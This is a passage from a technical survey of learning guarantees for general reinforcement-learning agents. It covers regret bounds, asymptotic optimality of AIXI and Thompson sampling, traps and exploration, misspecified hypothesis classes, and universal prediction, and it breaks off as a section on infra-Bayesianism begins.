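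If the distortion is Δ, the agent's long-run average reward is provably at most 4Δ below the best that any policy can achieve. In some environments, every policy that relies on the same agent states falls short of that best by at least Δ, so the bound is within a factor of four of the best possible one.

Here the exact form of the bound matters, because some loss remains in the limit. Earlier analyses of similar methods multiplied the distortion Δ by an *averaging time* τ. A policy's averaging time is the smallest τ for which its average reward over any T turns, starting from any history, is within τ/T of its long-run average. Suppose Δ is 0.0005 and τ is 1,000. The bound of 4Δ limits the lasting loss to 0.002 per turn, while τΔ allows 0.5. Neither bound tends to 0, but an agent that loses 0.2% of its reward is still useful, and it might not be useful if it loses half.

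A service station example shows how few agent states can be enough. Each customer pays $1 on arrival, and fast service costs $0.50 per turn. The number of arrivals depends on the longest of the last dozen service times, because slow service hurts the station's reputation. The agent's state records only whether a customer is present. The best policy is always to serve fast, which earns $0.50 per turn. In 200 simulations, the agent of Dong and colleagues raised its average earnings above those from slow service. Two simpler agents stuck with slow service. One of them occasionally tried fast service, but this hardly changed the longest of the twelve service times, so the trials showed no benefit.

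When the distortion is 0, the agent's regret does vanish, and we can ask how fast. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret over T turns is at most

(√(SA) + τ)·T^(4/5) + S·A·T^(1/5) + τ⁵,

where S is now the number of agent states and τ the averaging time of the best policy that uses them. The number of states of the environment doesn't appear, so the bound holds even for worlds far too complex for the agent to represent. This is a real advance over bounds that depend on the environment's size or diameter.

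However, the bound on regret per turn falls slowly. With two agent states, two actions and an averaging time of 100, it drops below 1% only after about 10²⁰ turns. If the agent knows its horizon in advance, Dong and colleagues can reduce the power of T from 4/5 to 2/3. They note that a √T bound can't be achieved in their setting unless it contains other terms that can be exponentially large in the number of states and actions.

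Dong and colleagues write that their agent can operate "with some level of competence in any environment". Traps limit this claim because the averaging time has to hold from every history, including those in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. In the two-button example, average reward is 1 from any history in heaven and 0 from any history in hell, so every policy has an infinite averaging time and the bound guarantees nothing.

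### A regret that can vanish again

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) respond to the same problem by changing what the agent is compared with. They object to the usual comparison with an optimal policy because the real world never returns to an earlier state, so after every turn the agent is in effect in a new environment created by its history. They propose judging the agent by how well it does in the environments it actually encounters.

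A *deviation* φ is a systematic change to the agent's behaviour, such as "always use this fixed policy instead". Let R(hₜ) be the discounted reward that the agent can expect over the next k turns after history hₜ, and let Rφ(hₜ) be the reward it could expect if it applied the deviation from that point on. Then

deviation regret = (1/T) Σ (Rφ(hₜ) − R(hₜ)), with the sum running over t = 1, …, T.

An agent is *hindsight rational* with respect to a set of deviations if its regret for each of them tends to 0. For example, in the limit, none of a given set of fixed policies should have done better than the agent did. Hindsight rationality doesn't require the environment to be an MDP, to reset or to be communicating.

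An agent never observes what would have happened under a deviation, but it can estimate this if it acts randomly enough. On some turns it will choose the same action as the deviation would, and it can give those turns more weight. This method works only if the agent has some chance of taking every action that the deviation would take. In a world with traps, such random exploration can lead the agent into them.

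Bowling and Elelimy accept a second objection, that deviation regret doesn't rank agents. Two agents in the same environment produce different histories and so face different situations. The agent with lower deviation regret may have adapted better, or it may have ended up in a situation where no deviation would help.

The two-button example shows how much these can differ. Suppose an agent goes to hell on the first turn. The deviation "press the other button" would have gained up to k turns' worth of reward in that turn's environment, but it gains nothing in any later environment, because no action in hell increases the reward. With k = 1,000, the average gain over a million turns is at most 0.001, and it tends to 0 as T grows. The agent is therefore hindsight rational, just as the robot with the broken arm had low regret under episodic scoring.

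Memory limits still matter too. The agent in this model acts through a small set of states, but the rule that picks its policy can use the entire history. A one-bit agent that keeps predicting flips in a stream of repetitions would therefore still have lasting regret for not switching to "always predict a repetition". Hindsight rationality measures whether an agent adapts to its situation, which is useful when there is no optimal policy to compare it with. It doesn't measure how much the agent lost on the way to that situation, or how much worse it does because its memory is limited.

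### Which questions need which kind of bound

We can use the earlier bounds on bad turns and trap entries to work out how small a regret is enough for a given conclusion. If regret is at most s·Δ, the agent loses Δ or more on at most a share s of turns. If regret is at most p·c, where c is the share of lifetime value lost by entering the trap, the expected discounted number of trap entries is at most p. Any vanishing regret will eventually be small enough for a conclusion that concerns only the limit, but for a conclusion about a particular agent, we have to compare s·Δ or p·c with the regret bound at that agent's horizon.

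| Question | What we need to know |
|---|---|
| Do mistakes of a fixed size become rare as the horizon grows? | That regret vanishes |
| Which of two algorithms has the better guarantee for extremely long lives? | Their rates |
| Is this agent's risk of entering a trap acceptable? | A bound at its own horizon, including the constant and the dependence on the problem |
| How long must an agent live to do well in a world we don't know? | A uniform bound, or an upper limit on the world's diameter or complexity |
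| How good is an agent that can't learn everything? | The size of its lasting regret, and the policy we compare it with |

An upper bound on regret that is too large for the purpose isn't evidence that the agent will behave badly. To show that it will, we would need a lower bound on its regret, such as the bound of one half in the two-button example.

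## What is guaranteed by converging to optimal play over time?

Every guarantee of vanishing regret has to exclude some computable environments, such as X-heaven or Y-heaven. Another line of research includes all of them but uses a weaker requirement, called *asymptotic optimality*. Under a fixed discount, the agent's play from then on must approach the best play still available as the agent gets older. Leike compares eight notions of optimality for very large classes of environments and concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only one that is achievable, non-trivial and independent of the choice of prior.

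### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

An agent's *value* on turn t is its expected discounted reward from then on, with the weights of the remaining turns scaled to add up to 1.

Let d(t) be the agent's shortfall, which is the highest value that any policy could still achieve after the agent's actual history, minus the agent's own value. The history is partly random, so d(t) can tend to 0 in different senses. In every environment of the class, an agent must satisfy one of these conditions:

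- *Strong* optimality: with probability 1, d(t) tends to 0.
- *Weak* optimality: with probability 1, the average of d(1), …, d(t) tends to 0.
- Optimality *in mean*: the expected value of d(t) tends to 0.

Strong optimality implies the other two, which both allow serious mistakes forever. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a bandit in which one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. An agent that pulls the bad lever only on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, because d(t) is at least 1 − γ on each of those turns.

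The reverse can also happen. Suppose an agent divides its life into blocks, each as long as everything before it, and independently plays badly throughout block n with probability 1/n. The probability of bad play tends to 0, so the agent is optimal in mean. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent plays badly in infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each one, that block makes up half of the agent's life so far.

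### Which versions can an agent achieve?

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, prove that for every computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

The proof starts with an environment where the action "up" gives reward ½ and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of down, because its shortfall is large at the start of each run. At γ = 0.99, the next 29 turns account for about a quarter of the remaining discounted weight, so after some turn T the policy never plays down 29 times in a row. The proof then changes the environment so that, after turn T, 29 downs in a row make every further down give reward 1. The agent never discovers this and still receives at most ½ per turn. Playing down from any later turn on would be worth about ¾, so d(t) stays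 at about ¼ forever.

This argument can fail for an agent that randomises. Suppose the agent plays down on turn t with probability t^(−1/29), whatever it did before. This probability tends to 0, so d(t) tends to 0 in the original environment. But the chance that a run of 29 downs starts on turn t is about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so such runs never stop occurring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, report that a randomising agent called Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if the discount is geometric, meaning that turn t has weight γᵗ. Inq explores more when it expects to gain more information.

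No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. For any such policy, we can write an environment that runs a copy of it and gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment is about as complex as the policy, so the result is worrying mainly if the world is adversarial or contains other learning agents.

If the agent need not be computable, whether it can be weakly optimal depends on the discount. For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It lists all the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. On turn t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of random actions that lasts log t turns. The bursts eventually outlast the agent's fixed horizon, and infinitely many of them happen to follow the best policy for the true environment. If that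 policy does noticeably better than the current hypothesis allows, the evidence refutes it.

These bursts take up only about 95 of the first million turns. But the guarantee is extremely slow to take effect. For γ = 0.99 and a shortfall of 0.1, the proof uses bursts of about 370 turns, and the agent's bursts don't get that long until around turn 10¹⁶⁰.

No deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal when turn t has a discount weight of 1/(t(t + 1)). At turn t, half of the remaining weight lies in the next t turns, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. To find a delayed reward, the agent may have to search for as many turns as it has already taken. If it keeps doing this, its average shortfall doesn't vanish, but if it stops, it may miss the reward.

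### Why AIXI can stop exploring

AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments, gives each environment a prior weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments, including random ones. His key idea was that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

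*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 overview, describes AIXI as exploring only until it is sufficiently certain about its environment, and presents this as natural. But an agent can be nearly certain and wrong, as in an example from Cohen and colleagues. Action A always gives a reward of ½. Action B gives a reward of 0 until some unknown turn i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to B never giving a reward of 1 and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting turn i, and γ is 0.9.

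On turn 0, trying B once and then settling on the better action is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking A. But suppose the agent tries B on turn 100 and gets no reward. The probability it assigns to B never giving reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes A forever. If B starts giving reward on turn 1,000, the agent's shortfall is ½ from then on. Its predictions about A remain perfectly accurate, but it never collects the evidence that would correct its beliefs about B.

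*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can do much worse under a bad prior. The prior depends on program length, which in turn depends on the programming language. For related systems that only predict a sequence, changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors, but no such result holds for AIXI, because the language can affect which actions it ever tries.

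For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior*. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but sends the agent to hell, where reward is always zero, if it ever deviates. Suppose the prior favours this environment 100 to 1 over the ordinary mixture of all environments. Both predict the same observations while the agent does nothing, so the odds never change. Deviating is worth at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, because the agent expects it to lead to hell with probability 100/101. As long as doing nothing promises more than 1% of the maximum reward, AIXI does nothing.

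This prior has full support, but the theorem that Bayes-optimal agents learn doesn't apply, because the class of all computable environments isn't learnable. Leike and Hutter point out that attempts to define a natural choice of language haven't succeeded, which weakens the objection that nobody would choose the language behind this prior. Orseau's result also doesn't need a contrived prior.

### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

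Leike and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent can be optimal in mean if it chooses its actions differently. Their agent uses *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933 and was originally a method for bandits:

1. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current probabilities for the hypotheses.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment until nearly all of the remaining discount weight has passed. At γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight lies in the next 460 turns or so.
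3. It updates its probabilities and draws again. Over time, the stretches cover an ever larger share of the weight.

In the example with actions A and B, if B fails on turn 100, the probability that it ever gives a reward is about 1%. A Bayes-optimal agent stops trying B at these odds. A Thompson sampler eventually draws a hypothesis under which B already gives a reward, so it tries B again. It does this forever, but less and less often.

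The general proof uses the same idea. The probability of the true environment doesn't tend to 0, so the agent keeps acting on it. If a false hypothesis also keeps a noticeable probability, the agent keeps acting on that too, which tests the hypothesis's predictions about its own best policy. In the limit, the agent nearly always draws hypotheses whose best policies are also nearly optimal in the true environment. The proof holds for every countable class that contains the true environment, even if the environments are random, have infinitely many states or contain traps.

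Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give a class of environments in which the agent has to keep checking whether taking two particular actions in a row has started to lead to a reward. After the first action, it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to acting for a whole stretch of time on the hypothesis that the two actions now lead to the reward. At γ = 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often.

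The agent may also explore far more than is sensible. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.9995, and one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one. With a horizon of 1,000 turns, the Bayes-optimal agent stays on the first lever and gives up only 0.5 in total reward.

### When optimal play implies low regret

Leike and colleagues derive a bound on regret from optimality in mean by assuming that the environment is *recoverable*. This means that however badly the agent has played up to turn t, the difference between the best value it can still achieve and the best value it could have achieved after optimal play tends to 0 as t grows. They prove that average undiscounted regret per turn then tends to 0, provided that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the agent's horizon grows more slowly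 than its age.

The proof relies on the agent doing nearly as well as possible from its current position, which by recoverability is nearly as good as any other it could have reached. Because the horizon is short compared with the number of turns so far, near-optimal discounted value on every late turn implies a near-optimal average reward.

Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the discount, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose the reward is 1 in one room and 0 in another, and it takes five turns to walk between them. At γ = 0.9, the optimal value in the zero-reward room is 41% lower than in the other room at every time step, so the environment isn't recoverable even though it is communicating.

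Leike and colleagues therefore suggest a discount whose horizon grows, with a weight of e^(−√t)/√t on turn t. The same walk then reduces the agent's value by about 2.5% on turn 10,000 and 0.25% on turn one million. With a growing horizon, every finite communicating POMDP is recoverable, so Thompson sampling's average regret goes to zero in these environments, though the theorem gives no rate.

### A universal agent without a model of the world

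*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that, unlike AIXI, Inq and the Thompson sampler, keeps no explicit hypotheses about its environment. Given its history, AIQI predicts how much discounted reward it will receive after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. With a small fixed probability τ, it acts at random instead.

For any tolerance ε above 0, Kim and Lee show how to set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, d(t) eventually stays at or below ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their theorem requires AIQI to act at random at most once in 10,000 turns on average and to predict its rewards over about 920 turns.

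The proof first shows that AIQI's predictions become accurate, even for short series of actions it rarely takes, because random exploration never stops. Once its predictions are accurate, AIQI nearly always takes the action that is best given how it will behave afterwards. If changing a single action would not help much on any of the next several hundred turns, no plan for those turns can help much either. Rewards after those turns hardly count.

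The theorem assumes a *grain of truth*, meaning that the predictors AIQI considers include the correct one. This is a strong assumption because the correct predictor depends on what AIQI will do, and AIQI's actions depend on its predictors. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device.

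They conclude that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an explicit world model. This is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which is about what we can recover from a competent agent's choices, not how the agent makes them.

### Optimal play in hell

In the two-button example, an agent in hell has a shortfall of 0, because every action there has the same value. So every policy is strongly optimal for X-heaven and Y-heaven, although no policy has regret below ½ in both. As Cohen and colleagues put it, asymptotic optimality requires the agent to do as well as it can from where it is, while low regret requires it to do as well as it could have from the beginning.

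The guarantee also concerns turns that hardly matter to the agent when it starts. With a horizon of 100 turns, turn 10,000 has about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the weight of turn 0. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this tension between discounting and taking a limit over time. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, but think these are probably impossible in such general classes of environments.

Learnability avoids this problem by letting γ tend to 1 while always measuring regret from turn 0, so the loss from an early trap still counts in full.

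Whether the agent that gives up on action B succeeds also depends on the choice of limit. At any fixed γ, it stops trying B too early in some environments, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. But with a longer horizon it keeps trying B for longer, until roughly turn 1/(1 − γ). No matter when B becomes worthwhile, an agent with a long enough horizon finds out. The environments contain no traps, and the Bayes-optimal agent learns the class.

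### Curiosity and destruction

Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalise an agent for entering a trap, and can even force it to enter one. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that is infinitely often in a recognisable kind of situation where some fixed computable course of action lasting k turns would destroy it with a probability of at least p. They also make the No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value doesn't approach its maximum of 1.

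The theorem shows that a strongly optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either destroy itself or stop getting such opportunities. For a weakly optimal agent, it covers only opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's turns.

Suppose an agent has jumped off a cliff n times, survived, and never jumps again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent will ever observe, but would give it the maximum reward forever after jump n + 1. The agent behaves the same way in that environment, so it keeps missing a large reward there and isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore keep jumping. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 0.004%. The argument relies on the No Heaven Assumption because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward would have little to gain by jumping.

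According to Cohen and colleagues, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything in this way even without the assumption. AIQI does too, because it explores at random at a fixed rate, so it will eventually carry out any short series of actions by chance.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many of its normal abilities to reach that point. The theorem doesn't prove this interpretation. A chess program can't destroy itself either, and nobody would call it incapacitated. The theorem also doesn't establish when the destruction will happen, and an agent that explores very rarely could survive for a long time.

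Given this result, Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. They also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Another option is to restrict the hypothesis class. If the agent rules out from the start that a further jump could lead to heaven, the proof no longer shows that it must jump, but the agent's guarantee then covers only the environments left in the class.

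## What happens when the true environment is not among the hypotheses?

Nearly every guarantee so far assumes that the true environment is in the agent's hypothesis class, which learning theorists call the *realizable* case. If the true environment is outside the class, learnability alone implies nothing about how well the agent will do in it.

### Why the truth is rarely among the hypotheses

An agent is part of its world, so a complete model of the world would have to describe everything in it, including the agent's own memory and the model stored there. An agent that compares many hypotheses also does far more computing than any one of them. If it runs every 20-bit program for a million steps, it takes about a trillion steps in total. None of its hypotheses, each of which runs for only a million, can then simulate a second agent of the same kind step by step.

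Unlimited computing power doesn't remove the problem. If a hypothesis predicts the agent's next action, and the agent's policy is to look up this prediction and do the opposite, the prediction will always be wrong. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains a related difficulty with Solomonoff's universal predictor. Its hypotheses are programs, and some programs run forever without printing their next bit. To avoid getting stuck on them, the predictor needs a halting oracle, an idealised device that can tell which programs eventually stop. The hypotheses don't have one, so none of them can describe a world that contains the predictor. For the same reason, AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI.

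Reflective oracles, which Kim and Lee also use, avoid this problem in theory. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer is false, but a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability 1/2, and there is no contradiction. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a universal predictor that uses such an oracle and belongs to its own hypothesis class. An idealised agent can therefore have hypotheses about agents as powerful as itself. However, no computer can run this predictor exactly, because reflective oracles are uncomputable, and an agent with limited time and memory is still too large to be included among its own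 hypotheses.

In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) call realizability "a fragile assumption that rarely holds in practice" and point out that theoretical guarantees can fail even when the model is only slightly wrong.

### A policy that fails on 010101…

An agent that learns a broad class of environments may still not behave sensibly outside it, as a simple counterexample shows. Action X always has a loss of 0 and action Y always has a loss of 1, and the agent observes either 0 or 1 on each turn. Its hypothesis class consists of all bandits. The agent plays Y as long as the observations follow the pattern 010101…, and plays X forever after the first deviation.

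This policy learns every bandit. If Y produces observation 1 with probability p, the next two observations both fit the pattern with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The expected number of turns on Y is therefore at most 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 8/3, so the regret is at most (8/3)(1 − γ). For p = 1/2 it is exactly

(1 − γ)(1 + γ/2 + γ²/4 + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2),

or about two turns' worth of loss in a whole life. The worst case is p ≈ 0.27, with about 2.15 turns' worth.

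Now suppose that the world produces 010101… whatever the agent does. The agent plays Y forever, and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

The agent can still fail when the environment is slightly noisy. Suppose it plays Y until more than a quarter of its observations have repeated the one before, and then switches to X for good. In any bandit, at least half of the observations on Y are repeats on average, so the agent soon switches. But in an environment where the observations alternate with only 1% repeats, it will probably play Y forever.

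No sensible designer would build either policy. Explore-then-commit, for example, would compare the average losses in the alternating world and choose X. But sensible algorithms can also fail when the true environment is outside their class. Suppose a bird tries lever 1 on even turns and lever 2 on odd turns, then commits to the better one. Lever 1 gives seeds on every even turn and never on odd turns, while lever 2 gives seeds 90% of the time. Lever 1 gives seeds in every trial, so the bird commits to it and then eats only every second turn. If it had kept alternating, it would have eaten 95% of the time. The regret is therefore about 0.45 at long horizons, and more trials in the same order don't help. Trying the levers in random order would prevent this particular mistake.

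### Why a wider class doesn't remove the problem

A two-state machine can produce the alternating sequence, so a natural response is to widen the class to all finite communicating POMDPs. This wider class is learnable, and a policy that learns the class cannot play Y forever in the alternating world.

But such a policy can fail on a different sequence, such as the one with a 1 in every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere, which starts 1110111001. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, so 6 is square-free and 12 isn't. Suppose the agent plays Y as long as its observations match this sequence, and X forever after the first deviation.

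While the agent plays only Y, a finite POMDP moves at random among finitely many states. It can match a fixed sequence forever with positive probability only if the sequence eventually becomes periodic. Otherwise it would have to keep returning to some state from which two different continuations were each nearly certain. The square-free sequence never becomes periodic, because counting up in equal steps from any square-free number eventually reaches a number that isn't square-free. In every finite POMDP, the probability that the observations still match therefore tends to 0, and so does the agent's regret. The convergence isn't uniform across finite POMDPs, since a ring of 1,000 states can reproduce the first 1,000 terms. If the environment does follow the square-free sequence, the agent plays Y forever.

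The same construction works for any sequence whose first n terms have probability tending to 0 under every hypothesis as n grows. In classes like these two, where the agent can repair its mistakes, it can still learn the class even if it behaves as badly as possible while its observations match the sequence. This hardly matters for a random string, because the true environment is very unlikely to produce exactly that string. The dangerous sequences are regular ones that the true environment produces naturally but no hypothesis can express. Infra-Bayesianism is meant to cover them with its partial hypotheses, called laws.

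### What Bayes-optimality rules out

Bayes-optimality is a stronger requirement than low regret, and sometimes it is enough to exclude these failures. Suppose that each turn's loss ℓ(a, o) depends only on the action a and the observation o. Suppose also that every hypothesis is *oblivious*, meaning that the observations don't depend on the agent's actions, and that at least one hypothesis with a positive prior gives every finite sequence of observations some chance. *If ℓ(a, o) < ℓ(b, o) for every observation o, a Bayes-optimal agent never plays b.*

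To prove this, suppose that a policy plays b after some history that its own actions allow. The agent gives this history a positive probability, because one of its hypotheses allows every sequence of observations. Changing the policy to play a at that point, and afterwards to continue as if it had played b, lowers the loss on this turn whatever the observation. Later observations keep the same probabilities, because no hypothesis makes them depend on actions, so the expected loss on later turns is unchanged. The changed policy has a lower expected loss overall, so the original wasn't Bayes-optimal.

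The conclusion holds even if the true environment isn't in the class. A Bayes-optimal agent that satisfies the conditions plays X in both the alternating world and the square-free world. A prior of one in a million on the hypothesis that every observation is a fair coin toss is enough to satisfy the last condition.

However, a nearly optimal policy can play b after a history that is very unlikely under every hypothesis. The theorem also fails if some hypothesis allows actions to influence later observations, because replacing b with a may then change what happens afterwards.

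### False promises

An agent that considers it possible that its actions influence its observations can be misled for a large part of its life. Suppose that observation 1 now adds 10 to the loss and observation 0 adds 0, while action Y still adds 1 and action X adds 0. Dividing by 11 would bring the loss back to the usual range. In the true environment the observations don't depend on the agent's actions, so the best policy is to always play X.

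But the observations spell out a message in Morse code. It promises 1,000 turns of observation 0 if the agent plays Y until turn 1,000. The agent does so, and the promised zeros don't arrive. A new message then promises 10,000 turns of zeros if the agent plays Y until turn 10,000, and so on.

Whether the agent obeys depends on its prior. Suppose hypothesis n is that the first n − 1 promises are false and the nth is true, and that its prior probability is proportional to 1/2ⁿ. These messages are extremely unlikely under every other hypothesis. After n − 1 broken promises, hypothesis n has about half of the remaining probability, so the agent always gives the current promise about an even chance of being true.

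Consider a promise made at turn T about turn 10T. We can pair each turn of obedience with a promised turn 9T turns later. Obeying adds 1 to the loss now and, with probability 1/2, saves 10 on the later turn. The agent obeys if

½ · 10 · γ^(9T) > 1, which for γ close to 1 means T < ln 5 / (9(1 − γ)).

The agent therefore plays Y at least until about turn ln 5/(9(1 − γ)), or 18% of its horizon (turn 179,000 for a horizon of a million turns). At any long horizon, these turns carry about 16% of the total discount weight, so the agent's regret doesn't tend to 0.

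None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap. Under hypothesis n, the agent's actions have consequences for a fixed number of turns, and these consequences become negligible as γ tends to 1. The class is learnable, and the Bayes-optimal agent learns it. The agent fails because the true environment, in which every promise is false, isn't in the class. If the class included that environment with a prior probability of 1%, the agent would ignore the messages from about the tenth on at any long horizon, and its regret would vanish.

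The prior in this example is contrived because it leaves out "every promise is false", a simpler hypothesis than "the first eleven promises are false and the twelfth is true". We can therefore ask whether a prior that favours simple hypotheses would avoid such failures.

### Predicting part of a sequence

The question is easier for a program that only predicts. Solomonoff's predictor uses a simplicity prior. *Realizable* here means that a computable distribution generates the whole sequence. Leike reports that in this case the predictor's beliefs about the entire future converge to those of the true distribution. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it converges to the correct predictions on all computable patterns. This definition also concerns sequences that are computable as a whole.

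*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences that only partly follow a rule. For example, every even bit may repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary and perhaps uncomputable. Classification has the same structure, since a simple rule may connect images of letters with their labels even if no simple rule determines which images arrive.

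Suppose a computable function looks at the history and either predicts the next bit or declines to, and is right whenever it predicts. The normalised version of Solomonoff's predictor provably learns every such rule, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct bit tends to 1 on the turns where the function predicts, whatever the other bits are.

The proof concerns programs that print the history so far and then a wrong bit. Since the rule is computable, we can stop each one at its first mistake, making it a program that prints one finite string and halts. Along any infinite sequence, such programs' share of the weight of all programs that fit the history shrinks to zero, so the weight on wrong bits becomes negligible.

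Normalisation is essential. Some programs stop or loop before they print the next bit, so in the plain version of the predictor the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than 1. The normalised version divides both by their sum. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane construct odd bits for which the plain version keeps assigning a substantial probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the correct even bit doesn't converge to 1. It still eventually assigns the correct bit a higher probability than the wrong one.

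Lattimore and colleagues left open how fast the errors shrink, where the error is the probability given to the wrong bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that, for some computable rule, the errors over the first N bits can add up to about log N/(log log N)², ignoring constants. This sum grows without limit, which disproves Lattimore and colleagues' suggestion that the sum of all errors might be at most proportional to the length of the rule.

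They also prove that the sum of the squared errors is bounded for each rule, so the errors tend to 0. The 2011 result relied on an unpublished proof that Bauwens and Kuznetsov couldn't find publicly, and their bound gives convergence without that proof. But the bound grows at least as fast as 2²ᵏ for a rule with a k-bit program, which is about a trillion for 20 bits. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, they improve the bound to roughly k³, or 8,000 for 20 bits, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

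It is also an open question whether Solomonoff's ordinary predictor learns rules that involve chance. Suppose each even bit is 0 with probability 80%, independently of everything else, and the odd bits are arbitrary. Kusum proves that the predicted probability of 0 on even bits converges to 80% for the predictor with a reflective oracle, but this doesn't settle whether it does for the ordinary predictor.

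The proof uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on the odd ones. The reflective predictor belongs to its own class, so this hybrid does too. The predictor can't do much worse than any member of the class, and it makes the same forecasts as the hybrid on the odd bits, so it must do nearly as well as the hybrid on the even ones. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The same proof doesn't work for the ordinary predictor because it isn't in its own class.

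These theorems about prediction don't transfer directly to agents, so they don't show that an agent with a simplicity prior would learn to play X in every oblivious world. The class of all computable environments contains traps, so a designer would first have to restrict the simplicity prior to a learnable class. An agent may also act on an unlikely hypothesis if the reward under that hypothesis would be large enough, whereas a predictor has no reason to.

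### Competing with a set of policies

*Agnostic* reinforcement learning drops the assumption that the agent has a correct model. The agent is given a set Π of policies and, after some experiments, must with high probability choose a policy whose value is at most ε below that of the best policy in Π. This must hold in every MDP with the given states, actions and horizon, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the true MDP belonging to a smaller class. If every policy in Π is poor, however, the agent's choice may be poor too.

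The simplest method is to try every policy often enough to estimate its value. Ignoring logarithms, this takes about |Π|/ε² episodes, where |Π| is the number of policies. For 1,000 policies and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 episodes. For some sets of policies, no algorithm does much better.

For other policy classes, far fewer episodes are enough because many policies lead to the same few situations. Jia and colleagues measure this with the *spanning capacity* of Π, which is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach on a single turn of an episode in any deterministic MDP. It is never larger than |Π|.

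For example, suppose each policy takes action 1 in one particular state and action 0 in all others. With a million possible states on each of 20 turns, there are 20 million policies. But in an MDP without randomness, a policy can leave the "always 0" path at most once, on one of the 20 turns. The policies can therefore reach at most 21 state-action pairs on the last turn, and the spanning capacity is 21.

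A large spanning capacity makes learning slow because a reward may be hidden at any of the reachable pairs, and each episode checks only one of them. If the agent has a simulator it can start in any state, a small spanning capacity also suffices for efficient learning, up to factors that depend on the episode length and the logarithm of |Π|.

A small spanning capacity isn't sufficient for learning efficiently *online*, where the agent can only run whole episodes from the start. Jia and colleagues construct a set of policies with a small spanning capacity for which the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently online if the set also has the sunflower property, which many policy sets of interest have.

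Both results require a reset before every trial. Suppose Π contains only "press X" and "press Y", and the agent faces the heaven and hell buttons. The spanning capacity of Π is 2, and with resets the agent needs one episode for each button. Without resets, the first press permanently settles the outcome, so the earlier bound of one half still applies. A homing strategy can replace the reset in a connected POMDP, but the guarantee then depends again on an assumption about the true environment.

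## Can hypotheses that describe only part of the world give better guarantees?

People learn that a hot stove burns without modelling everything else in the kitchen. An agent whose hypotheses are complete environments can't do this directly, because each hypothesis has to give a probability for every observation, including those unrelated to the stove. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, lets a hypothesis specify some features of the environment and leave the rest open. If the true environment has those features, the agent gets a guarantee even though none of its hypotheses describes that environment completely.

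### Credal sets

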